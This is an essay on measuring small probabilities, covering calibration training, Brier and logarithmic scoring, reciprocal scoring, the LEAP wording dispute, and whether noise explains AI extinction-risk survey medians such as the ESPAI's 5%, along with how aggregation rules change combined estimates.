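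Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, compared the accuracy of trained and untrained people who worked alone. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, on which someone who always says 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5 and lower is better:

| Year | Untrained | Trained in probability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
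| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, measured overconfidence in the competition's first three years. Among people working alone, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.3 percentage points without training and 2.0 points with it. Among people working in teams, training reduced the gap from 2.8 to 0.7 points, although this drop was not statistically significant on its own. The benefit didn't fade over the roughly nine-month forecasting year. Forecasters saw their scores throughout, which Moore and colleagues suspect helped the benefit last. People in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first, so experience alone didn't improve calibration.

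These are impressive results for an hour of training, and random assignment makes them more convincing than a before-and-after comparison would. But both papers analyze the same project, so neither independently confirms the other. Chang and colleagues also excluded everyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, and we don't know how much the training would have helped less committed people.

The training's effect on very small probabilities is also unclear. Among people working alone, overconfidence fell mostly because confidence dropped by 1.4 points, rather than because accuracy improved. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% is 99.9% confident that humanity will survive. If training took 1.4 points off that confidence too, their answer would rise to 1.5%, fifteen times as high. A thoughtful trainee wouldn't apply the lesson so mechanically, but the Canadian analysts did become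 less confident even where they were already underconfident.

The tests contained very few small probabilities. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants couldn't answer below 50%, and the intelligence agency that ran the tournament avoided questions about events it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because such questions were too easy. Even so, about 8% of the tournament's forecasts expressed complete certainty. These came true only 84% of the time, so outcomes that people had ruled out happened in about one case in six. These forecasters would probably have done better on a broader set of questions, since the agency had picked uncertain ones, but their errors are still a reason not to take every answer of 0% literally.

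### How many events it takes

Suppose that a forecaster gives small probabilities to 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If each had really had a 1% chance, the probability of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

By the usual 95% standard, 300 non-events rule out an average chance above about 1%, but they can't distinguish 0.5% from 0.1% or one in a billion. In general, *n* non-events put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the chance, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-events, and lowering it to 1 in 15 million takes about 45 million.

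Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve this. Moore and colleagues had 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people, but on only 344 questions. Even if every question had concerned a rare event and none had happened, the limit would have been about 0.9%. The average forecaster answered 65 questions. If all 65 events had a 1% chance, there would be a 52% chance that none happened, and a person who said 0% every time would then have a perfect record.

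The calculation also assumes the events are independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that without feedback on earlier outcomes, people should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they consider the events independent. They suggest efforts to train people to be calibrated may therefore be misplaced. This is a serious problem for forecasts about AI, because if a hundred questions about different AI accidents all depend on how fast AI improves, a forecaster who gets the speed wrong may get most of them wrong together, so the questions are not a hundred separate tests.

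In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose training forecasters on simulated worlds, including practice at probabilities below 1%. A computer can run a simulation thousands of times, producing enough rare events to score the forecasts. For example, forecasters could practice on some climate models with steady trends and others with accelerating change. But Karger and colleagues acknowledge a century of research showing that skills are hard to transfer from one subject to another. Someone who learns to spot 0.1% risks in a simulated climate may be no better at judging the risk of extinction from AI.

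### What a tenfold error costs

Scores also give people little reason to get small probabilities right. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the version with a maximum of 2 is twice as large for yes-or-no questions. The *logarithmic score* is

−ln(the probability given to what happened)

Someone who says 1% gets a logarithmic score of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 4.6 if it does. Lower is better for both scores, and both are *proper*, which means that people get the best score they can expect by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average cost of the error is

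Brier: (*q* − *p*)²

Logarithmic: *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

| True chance | Forecast | Average Brier cost | Average logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 1 in 15 million | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 1 in 15 million | 0.0001 | 0.109 |

By the Brier score, saying 1% when the true probability is 0.1% is a smaller mistake than saying 51% when it is 50%. If a researcher offered forecasters $100 minus $100 times their Brier score, the tenfold error would cost them less than a cent on average. In the tournament's first year, training improved the Brier score by 0.04, or 0.02 on the scale in this table, which is about 250 times the average penalty for that error. The tournament results therefore provide almost no evidence about small probabilities.

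The logarithmic score penalizes the same error 34 times as heavily as saying 51% when the true probability is 50%. Karger and colleagues recommend it for existential risks for this reason and because of how it scores absolute certainty. Anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no later forecasts can offset.

The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a cautious forecaster may overstate a small risk, even though honest answers score best on average. Someone who believes that a risk is 1 in 15 million loses only 0.01 on average by saying 1%, and avoids a terrible score if they have misjudged it. The logarithmic score also can't make up for a lack of events. If none of the 300 events happens, whoever said 0% every time gets the best score under either rule.

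Karger and colleagues oppose scoring that punishes underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, although some people think underestimates are much worse. They want forecasters to report what they believe and leave policymakers to decide how cautious to be. They expect people who see the threats as imminent to be the most willing to exaggerate. An expert who suspects that officials ignore any risk below 1% might also exaggerate in a survey, reporting 2% for a risk they put at 0.2%. Such answers would be systematically too high, and neither an attention check nor a coherence check would reveal the bias.

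### Scoring people on what others will say

Forecasters can't learn from feedback that arrives in 2100. *Intersubjective scoring* gives them feedback within days by comparing their answers with other people's instead of with events. In *reciprocal scoring*, Karger and colleagues' version, the organizers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast.

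The argument for this method assumes that the teams have similar abilities and can't communicate. If each team expects the other to study the question carefully, it can best predict the other's answer by studying the evidence and estimating the event's probability itself. On questions that had already been settled, people who predicted other forecasters well also tended to predict events well.

The main objection is that the method rewards conformity. John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. Similarly, a forecaster who believes that extinction has a 0.1% chance but expects the other team to say 3% will score best by answering 3%. Teams could also settle on an obvious number such as 5% without doing any work. Karger and colleagues think that careful rules can make collusion and lazy guessing unattractive.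 They would trust the method only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict real events.

Reciprocal scoring rewards a team for predicting another team's forecast. For small probabilities, this may reduce random error, because a team that expects the other to give a sensible answer has to think before choosing a number. But it can preserve a systematic error that everyone shares. If most forecasters write 5% for any risk that seems small but not zero, a team that is good at predicting other forecasters will also write 5%.

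Researchers can separate belief from prediction by asking for both. The person in the example would then report 0.1% as their own estimate and 3% as their prediction of the other team's median. Researchers can score only the prediction soon, but the difference between the two numbers shows how far the person thinks they are from the consensus.

### The LEAP wording dispute

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert in LEAP saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. However, the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of what had happened, not how likely rapid progress was.

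Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win. Likewise, if someone asked what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will agree that a certain volcano has erupted, the sensible answers would be close to 0% or 100%, however likely an eruption is.

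The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out how far the numbers could diverge. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel will pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and with 20% probability if it isn't. The probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The distortion can be much larger when the believed probability is small. Someone who gives a scenario a 0.1% chance, but expects 5% of panelists to choose it by mistake even if it doesn't happen, should predict that about 5% will choose it. Nearly all of that prediction would come from the mistakes they expect, not from their belief in the scenario.

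One of the report's authors replied that the wording allowed the institute to score the answers later, since votes can be counted even though people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Karger added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what the other panelists will say. titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable but doubted that respondents had understood this one, which came with more than three pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

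By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the text and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The data are still ambiguous, because some respondents probably gave a probability and others a share of the panelists, and nobody can tell which answers are which. The problem has a limited effect, since this was one of 18 questions and the institute supported its main findings with several kinds of evidence. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate, scorable question about the panel.

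### How accurate were the XPT's forecasters?

The XPT offers a rare chance to compare participants' extinction forecasts with their accuracy on nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public.

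Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. As with the 300 non-events, when none of the events happens, a formula that ignores all risks outscores a person who correctly puts each of them at 1%.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models, covering mathematics (MATH), academic subjects (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and on the International Mathematical Olympiad:

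| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performed at gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster progress in language models made all four outcomes more likely, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Treating them as independent would imply that the experts gave the whole set a probability about 65 times as high as the superforecasters did.

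The experts' advantage on AI may also come from a general tendency to expect rapid change in their own field. Experts did worse on climate technology, where change was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Such a tendency would improve forecasts of AI benchmarks, worsen forecasts of hydrogen costs, and raise estimates of extinction risk whether or not the risk is high.

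The results give superforecasters a reason to reconsider their median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. The benchmarks are evidence about how soon advanced AI will arrive, but not about whether it would kill everyone, so how much a superforecaster should change the estimate depends on how they arrived at it. Suppose one of them gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.76% chance of causing extinction if it did. Becoming certain that it will arrive would only double the estimate, to 0.76%. If they had instead given it a 10% chance of arriving and a 3.8% chance of then causing extinction, the same change would raise the estimate tenfold, to 3.8%, which is above the AI experts' median of 3%.

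In the XPT, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because 38 questions measure a person's accuracy imprecisely, and imprecise measurement pulls correlations toward zero. If accuracy in the XPT was as unstable as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy in one survey had a correlation of only 0.26 with accuracy in another, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2.

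More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has affirmed it, the superforecasters would get a logarithmic score of 4.6 and the experts 2.4; if he has not, they would get 0.01 and 0.09 respectively.

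## How much of the AI risk survey results noise can explain

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but we can ask whether noise alone could have produced the answers that AI risk surveys have collected. Four of these surveys asked specialists for a probability:

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | June to October 2022 | AI experts and 88 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
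| ESPAI | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP, ninth wave | May to June 2026 | The panel's experts | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

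The surveys cover very different events. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, so most of humanity could survive. The summit survey covered all causes, not just AI, and one participant put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The summit's participants had also chosen to work on such risks, so a high median is unsurprising. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

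The XPT medians are imprecise because the groups were small. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'. A different sample of AI experts could easily have given a median several times higher or lower.

The ESPAI is much larger, and it asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. Everyone received the first question in the table below and one of the other three:

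| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming AI that outperforms people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

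The survey therefore has four means, and a quoted average is hard to interpret without knowing which question produced it. These results are from 2023, although the journal version appeared only in October 2025. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on criticisms of the method still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in late 2025.

### What the 2026 polls add

Recent polls of the public have mostly asked about policy rather than probabilities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right, and 8% too slow. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. A September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that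 Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Random clicking can't explain why a 64% majority answered "too fast". Someone who picks one of three answers at random chooses "too fast" only a third of the time, so random answers lower the figure. If 5% of the sample answered at random, the share among everyone else would be almost 66%.

But these polls are weak evidence of how likely people think a catastrophe is. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that job losses were the main concern, and someone with that worry can want slower AI progress while believing the probability of extinction is zero.

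The same caution applies to researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 35% preferred slower progress, while 38% preferred faster. Opinion may have shifted in three years, but the ESPAI asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, not what they wanted companies or governments to do. Neither result can be converted into a probability of extinction.

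### Could careless answers produce these numbers?

Suppose that every sincere respondent believes the risk is 0.1% and that the rest pick a whole number from 0 to 100 at random. A random number is at least 10 about 90% of the time. For 38% of all respondents to answer at least 10%, the share of careless respondents would have to be

0.38 / 0.90 ≈ 42%

To raise the median to 5%, about 53% would have to be careless. The three questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment require similar shares, and they also allow a second check, because so much random clicking would produce a very high mean:

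| Question | Careless share needed | Mean this would produce | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 years | 46% | 23% | 14.4% |
| AI advances | 52% | 26% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 57% | 29% | 19.4% |

The actual means are far lower, so the ESPAI answers don't look like a mixture of tiny probabilities and random clicks. The spread of the answers doesn't fit that mixture either. On the question about AI advances, Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points. Since the median was 5%, the highest quarter of answers must have started between 19% and 24%. If 52% of respondents had clicked at random, that quarter would have started at about 52%.

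For the question about an "extremely bad" outcome, 42% is too low an estimate. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so random answers would average 20% rather than 50%. If careless respondents were equally likely to choose any division, about 58% of all respondents would have to be careless for 38% to put at least 10% on the worst outcome. About 18% of all respondents would then put at least 25% on it, but only one in ten did.

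The ESPAI's questions about AI milestones also serve as an accidental attention check. Each asked for three pairs of probabilities and years, and the probability that a milestone has been reached can't fall as time passes. About 200 of 2,752 respondents (7%) broke this rule at least once. Three different numbers entered at random will be in the right order only one time in six, and respondents answered more than six of these questions on average. Almost everyone who entered random numbers throughout should therefore be among the 200, along with some people who misunderstood the question.

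The check can miss some careless respondents. Someone who typed 10, 50 and 90 every time would pass it, and some people may have stopped paying attention before they reached the extinction questions near the end. But there would have to be at least six times as many careless respondents as the check suggests to explain the results.

If 7% of the answers about AI advances were random, removing them would lower the share who gave at least 10% from 47% to about 44%, and the mean from 16.2% to about 13.7%. The median on the question that everyone received would still be 5%. Careless answers may well have raised the mean by a few points, but they can't explain the typical answer.

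### Agreement, anchors and rounding

A tendency to agree with survey questions doesn't explain the result well either. The question that everyone received listed "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes side by side, so this tendency would not have favored the bad outcome, yet the median for it was still 5%.

The means are harder to trust. The question about an "extremely bad" outcome was conditional on AI already outperforming people, and it covered other disasters besides extinction and disempowerment. Both should raise the answers, yet its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the question about AI advances. The format is a likely reason, because someone who has no idea can answer 50% about a single outcome but can't give 50% to each of five. Some of the high answers to the other questions may therefore have meant "I don't know".

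Asking people to divide 100% among five outcomes may also bias their answers by suggesting a default of 20% for each. A person who believes the risk is 0.1% but moves a quarter of the way toward 20% will answer about 5%. The two types of question could therefore produce the same median answer for different reasons.

Anchoring on published figures can't explain where the 5% first came from. AI Impacts found a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in 2016, long before P(doom) became mainstream. Later respondents may have had the earlier results in mind, but Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers in which the median for the same outcome was 2%.

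Rounding can explain the median but not the upper half of the answers. Suppose that everyone believes the probability is 0.1%, that 7% of respondents click at random, and that half of the others write 5% because they use only multiples of 5 and won't answer zero. The median would then be 5%, as in the ESPAI. But only about 6% of respondents would answer 10% or more, whereas 47% of ESPAI respondents did so when asked about AI advances.

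Grace makes a similar argument in the FAQ. If people who write 5% really mean less than 1%, she asks, do people who write 10% mean less than 2%, and what do people who write 50% mean? She also argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. This second argument doesn't apply to people who use only multiples of 5 and avoid zero.

### A format effect that everyone shares

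One kind of noise could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that being asked for a percentage multiplies everyone's odds by about 53. The answers would then correspond to these beliefs:

| Answer | Belief |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 15% |

The respondents would keep the same order, so the same person would give the median answer, and the median would be off by as much as that answer is. Removing the highest answers or anyone who failed an attention check wouldn't help. The data would still show real disagreement, but mostly between people who believe the probability is 0.1% and people who believe it is 1% or 2%.

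We don't know whether researchers are subject to such a large effect. When Karger's team gave the public a new format and a list of examples, the median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, so a factor of 53 is conceivable. But the only direct measurement of a format effect on the ESPAI's respondents concerned the arrival of human-level AI, where the odds differed by a factor of about 2.4 between the two versions. If the effect on extinction were that small, an answer of 5% would correspond to a belief of about 2%.

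Experts in other surveys have given very small probabilities. In LEAP, half of the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% or less if progress is slow, while their median for 2100 was 2%. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was about 0.02% by 2030 and 3% by 2100. Reluctance to give smaller numbers evidently doesn't explain why these experts answered "a few percent" for 2100.

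This is good evidence against a large format effect, but it comes from people who had agreed to make many forecasts, while the typical ESPAI respondent spent about 16 minutes on the entire survey. Some experts may also have settled on a few percent for 2100 without much thought, then chosen a much smaller number for 2030 because the date was so close.

AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of the next survey's respondents a "1 in ___" blank instead of asking for a percentage.

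### The dispute over the ESPAI

Some AI researchers think the survey's questions were loaded. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. He doesn't think every researcher accepts that assumption. His objection applies to the question about extremely bad outcomes, but the three questions about extinction or disempowerment didn't require the assumption, and their mean answers were higher.

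Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complains that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Describing a mechanism would make it clearer what people were estimating, but it might not lower their answers, because the question about losing control came closest to naming a mechanism and had the highest median.

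Grace replies that it is worth having at least one survey that asks whether researchers take existential risk seriously. She also points out that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Comparing the two halves would show whether mentioning extinction early raised their probability estimates.

An open question gives a different impression of what researchers think. The UCL team that found only 3% of them naming existential risk as their greatest worry describes this as "a very different story" from the extinction headlines in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

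But the ESPAI's respondents had similar priorities. About 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues ranked 11 scenarios by extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals came only seventh.

Critics also point out that some of the survey's funding came from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority. Funding could influence the results through the choice of questions, the invitations or the analysis. Outsiders can check much of this because AI Impacts has published all the questions and the anonymized data.

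A more serious criticism is that the answers are too sensitive to wording to express beliefs. Grace and colleagues accept that large framing effects are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. In the FAQ, Grace defends the headline result by noting that four wordings gave medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one oddly phrased sentence. But all four questions asked for percentages and mentioned extinction, so any effect of that shared format would not make the medians differ.

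Grace's other main defense is that people who know the subject don't give lower numbers. The median for extinction or disempowerment was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought little about it. If beginners said 5% only because they were bad at expressing a tiny probability, we would expect the first group's median to be lower.

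Grace and colleagues raise the possibility that some people think about AI risk because they are already worried. People who follow the subject have also seen more published estimates, which may have influenced their answers. The comparison makes it less likely that inexperience explains the 5%, but it can't show that the answers from the group that has thought more about AI risk are free of the same error.

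Finally, the enormous spread of the answers, which skeptics point to, doesn't show that people answered insincerely or at random. In the XPT, the highest superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Most of these people must be badly wrong, but economists who disagree about next year's inflation aren't answering at random, and neither are people who disagree about AI if they give the same answers when asked again.

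Kestin and Soares describe a Harvard event that shows why it matters to ask the same question twice. The audience chose among seven probability ranges, and the mean before the event was 50.5%. Random clicking would have produced a mean of 50%, so the mean alone could not rule it out. But 61% of participants chose the same range again after the event, about an hour later, whereas random clickers would do so only one time in seven. Some surely remembered their first answer, but most participants can't have been clicking at random.

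How people changed their answers also varied with their familiarity with the subject. Of the 15 participants who had heard only a little about it, 60% moved to a higher range. None of the ten self-described experts did, although two moved to a lower one. We would expect this if newcomers held their beliefs less firmly, but they may also have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker.

### People who didn't answer

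Non-response is a separate problem from noise. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached took part in 2023. If 47% of them gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment, the share among everyone it reached could in theory be anywhere from 7% to 92%. The real uncertainty is much smaller, because the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. The median was also still 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject, so committed activists can't have produced it. Women, people in industry and highly cited researchers were less likely to respond, but citation counts made little difference to the answers. People who had studied in Asia were also somewhat underrepresented, and their median was higher than that of Europeans and North Americans (10% against 5%), so including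 more of them would tend to raise the results. Still, people can stay away because of their opinions. Dietterich read the questions and declined, and in 2024 two of the 12 people who gave AI Impacts a reason for not taking part said they wanted to prevent harmful consequences of such research.

### Answers that change with the conditions

Even if we don't trust the size of a probability, we can check whether it changes sensibly when the question changes. In the ESPAI, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment when the question had no deadline, and 41% did when it specified the next 100 years. Answers should be higher without a deadline, and chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap between groups of this size. Respondents were less consistent on the question about losing control of AI, which drew higher answers than the broader question about AI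 advances.

LEAP offers a better test because it asked about two scenarios and three dates. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe were:

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
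| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The probabilities rise with time and with the speed of progress, as they should. People who clicked at random or wrote 5% for every small risk would have given about the same answer six times. An error that adds the same amount to every answer could be at most 0.08 percentage points, because a larger one would make the belief behind the 0.08% answer negative.

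An error that multiplies all the answers is much harder to rule out. If every number in the table were 50 times too high, the true chances by 2100 would be 0.04% and 0.2%, but rapid progress would still make a catastrophe five times as likely. In the public survey that accompanied the XPT, AI's share of the total risk also stayed fairly steady while the probabilities fell sharply. So the experts' views about how much the speed of progress matters could be meaningful even if their probabilities are far too high.

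The experts' answers also imply a risk of about 5% from causes other than AI whether AI progress is rapid or slow, though the survey didn't require them to be consistent in this way. With rapid progress, they gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI, which leaves about 5%. With slow progress, they gave a 2% chance of one from AI, and the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of about 6.7%, which again leaves about 5%. This makes sense, because the speed of AI progress should change the risk from AI much more than the risk from, say, a natural pandemic. The check is only rough, because the medians can come from different people.

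The ratio of five may be exaggerated because experts who consider both scenarios know that their answers ought to differ. People also like round numbers, and the medians for rapid progress were 1%, 5% and 10%. Someone who wanted to go well above 2% might have chosen 10% just because it was round. The Forecasting Research Institute could check this by showing each expert only one scenario.

Differences between groups can be informative too. In the XPT, superforecasters gave AI extinction a median probability about one-eighth as high as AI experts did on the same question. Their low median more likely reflects doubts about extinction in particular than a greater comfort with small numbers, because in LEAP they gave a higher probability than the experts to a less extreme danger. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion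 in damage at 70%, compared with 62% among the experts.

The public's median for the same event was 35%. If people shared the experts' belief but moved toward 50% because they felt unsure, they would have answered between 50% and 62%. So the public seems to find this kind of accident less likely than the experts do, although in the XPT's percentage format the public's median for extinction from AI was 2%, nearly as high as the AI experts' 3%.

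## Combining many small probabilities into one figure

The 1,321 answers to the ESPAI question about AI advances had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The two figures differ because every rule for combining answers rests on an assumption about why people disagree. When probabilities are small, the choice of rule can affect the combined figure more than the choice of respondents.

Suppose ten people give these answers: 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Four common rules turn them into four different figures:

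| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the answers and divide by ten | 9.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest answers, then take the mean | 5.2% |
| Median | Take the midpoint of the two middle answers, 1% and 5% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Convert the answers to odds, multiply them, take the tenth root and convert back | 1.4% |

The last rule amounts to averaging the log odds. In this sample they average −1.84, which means odds of about 1 to 69, or 1.4%.

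Changing one or two answers shows where each rule is fragile:

| Change to the sample | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 5.2% | 3% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% becomes 1 in a quadrillion | 9.2% | 5.2% | 3% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% becomes 0% | 9.2% | 5.2% | 3% | 0% |
| The 50% answer is removed | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Both answers of 5% become 0.1% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

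The 50% answer accounts for more than half of the mean. If that answer was a stray click, removing it halves the mean. The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness, since one extremely low answer can pull it down without limit. A single zero makes it zero, whatever the other nine people answered.

Analysts sometimes replace zeros with a tiny number to avoid this, but the result then depends on the number they choose. If someone in the sample had answered 0% instead of 0.01%, replacing the zero with 1 in a million would give a combined figure of 0.9%, and replacing it with 1 in a billion would give 0.45%. This matters in practice because some of the XPT's extinction forecasts were exactly zero.

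The last row of the table shows the result if the two people who said 5% believe the probability is 0.1% and rounded up to avoid zero. Correcting their answers lowers the median by a factor of ten but hardly changes the mean.

### What each rule assumes

The usual argument for averaging supposes that there is one right probability and that everybody sees it with some random error. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, write the resulting rule as

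pooled answer = φ⁻¹(average of φ(*p*))

where φ is the scale on which the errors balance. If people are as likely to be 2 percentage points too high as 2 points too low, φ leaves the probabilities unchanged and the rule is the arithmetic mean. If they are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten, φ is the log odds and the rule is the geometric mean of odds. The second assumption is more plausible near zero, where nobody can be 2 points too low about a risk of 0.1%.

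The median needs a weaker assumption, that about as many people answer too high as too low, however large their errors are. It also doesn't depend on the scale, except when the number of answers is even and it is the midpoint of the middle two. The midpoint of 1% and 5%, for example, is 3% in percentage points but about 2.3% in log odds.

A trimmed mean works well when a small share of the answers at each end is worthless and the errors in the rest cancel out when measured in percentage points. The analyst should decide how much to trim before seeing the data. In this sample, dropping two answers from each end instead of one lowers the result from 5.2% to 3.6%.

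Random clicking raises the geometric mean of odds much less than the ordinary mean, but a single answer of 0 reduces it to zero. If 95% of respondents say 0.1% and 5% click at random, the mean rises to about 2.6%, as in the earlier example, while the geometric mean of odds rises only to about 0.14%, because the random clicks average 50% on the log-odds scale. On a whole-number slider from 0 to 100, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 50 random clickers chooses 0. If another chooses 100, the geometric mean is undefined.

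Satopää and his co-authors doubt that forecasts differ only through random error, which would require everyone to have applied the same method to the same data and made many small mistakes. People who disagree about AI by a factor of a thousand usually have different information or different views of how the world works. When they do, averaging their forecasts doesn't cancel out their disagreements on any scale.

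### Averaging odds or probabilities

Forecasters have argued for years about whether to average probabilities or log odds. One argument for log odds is that the mean probability barely changes when a very small estimate gets much smaller. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the mean is 5.05%. If the second expert says one in a billion instead, the mean only falls to 5%, although that expert's estimate is a million times smaller. Averaging the log odds, which gives the geometric mean of the odds, lowers the combined probability from about 1% to about 1 in 95,000.

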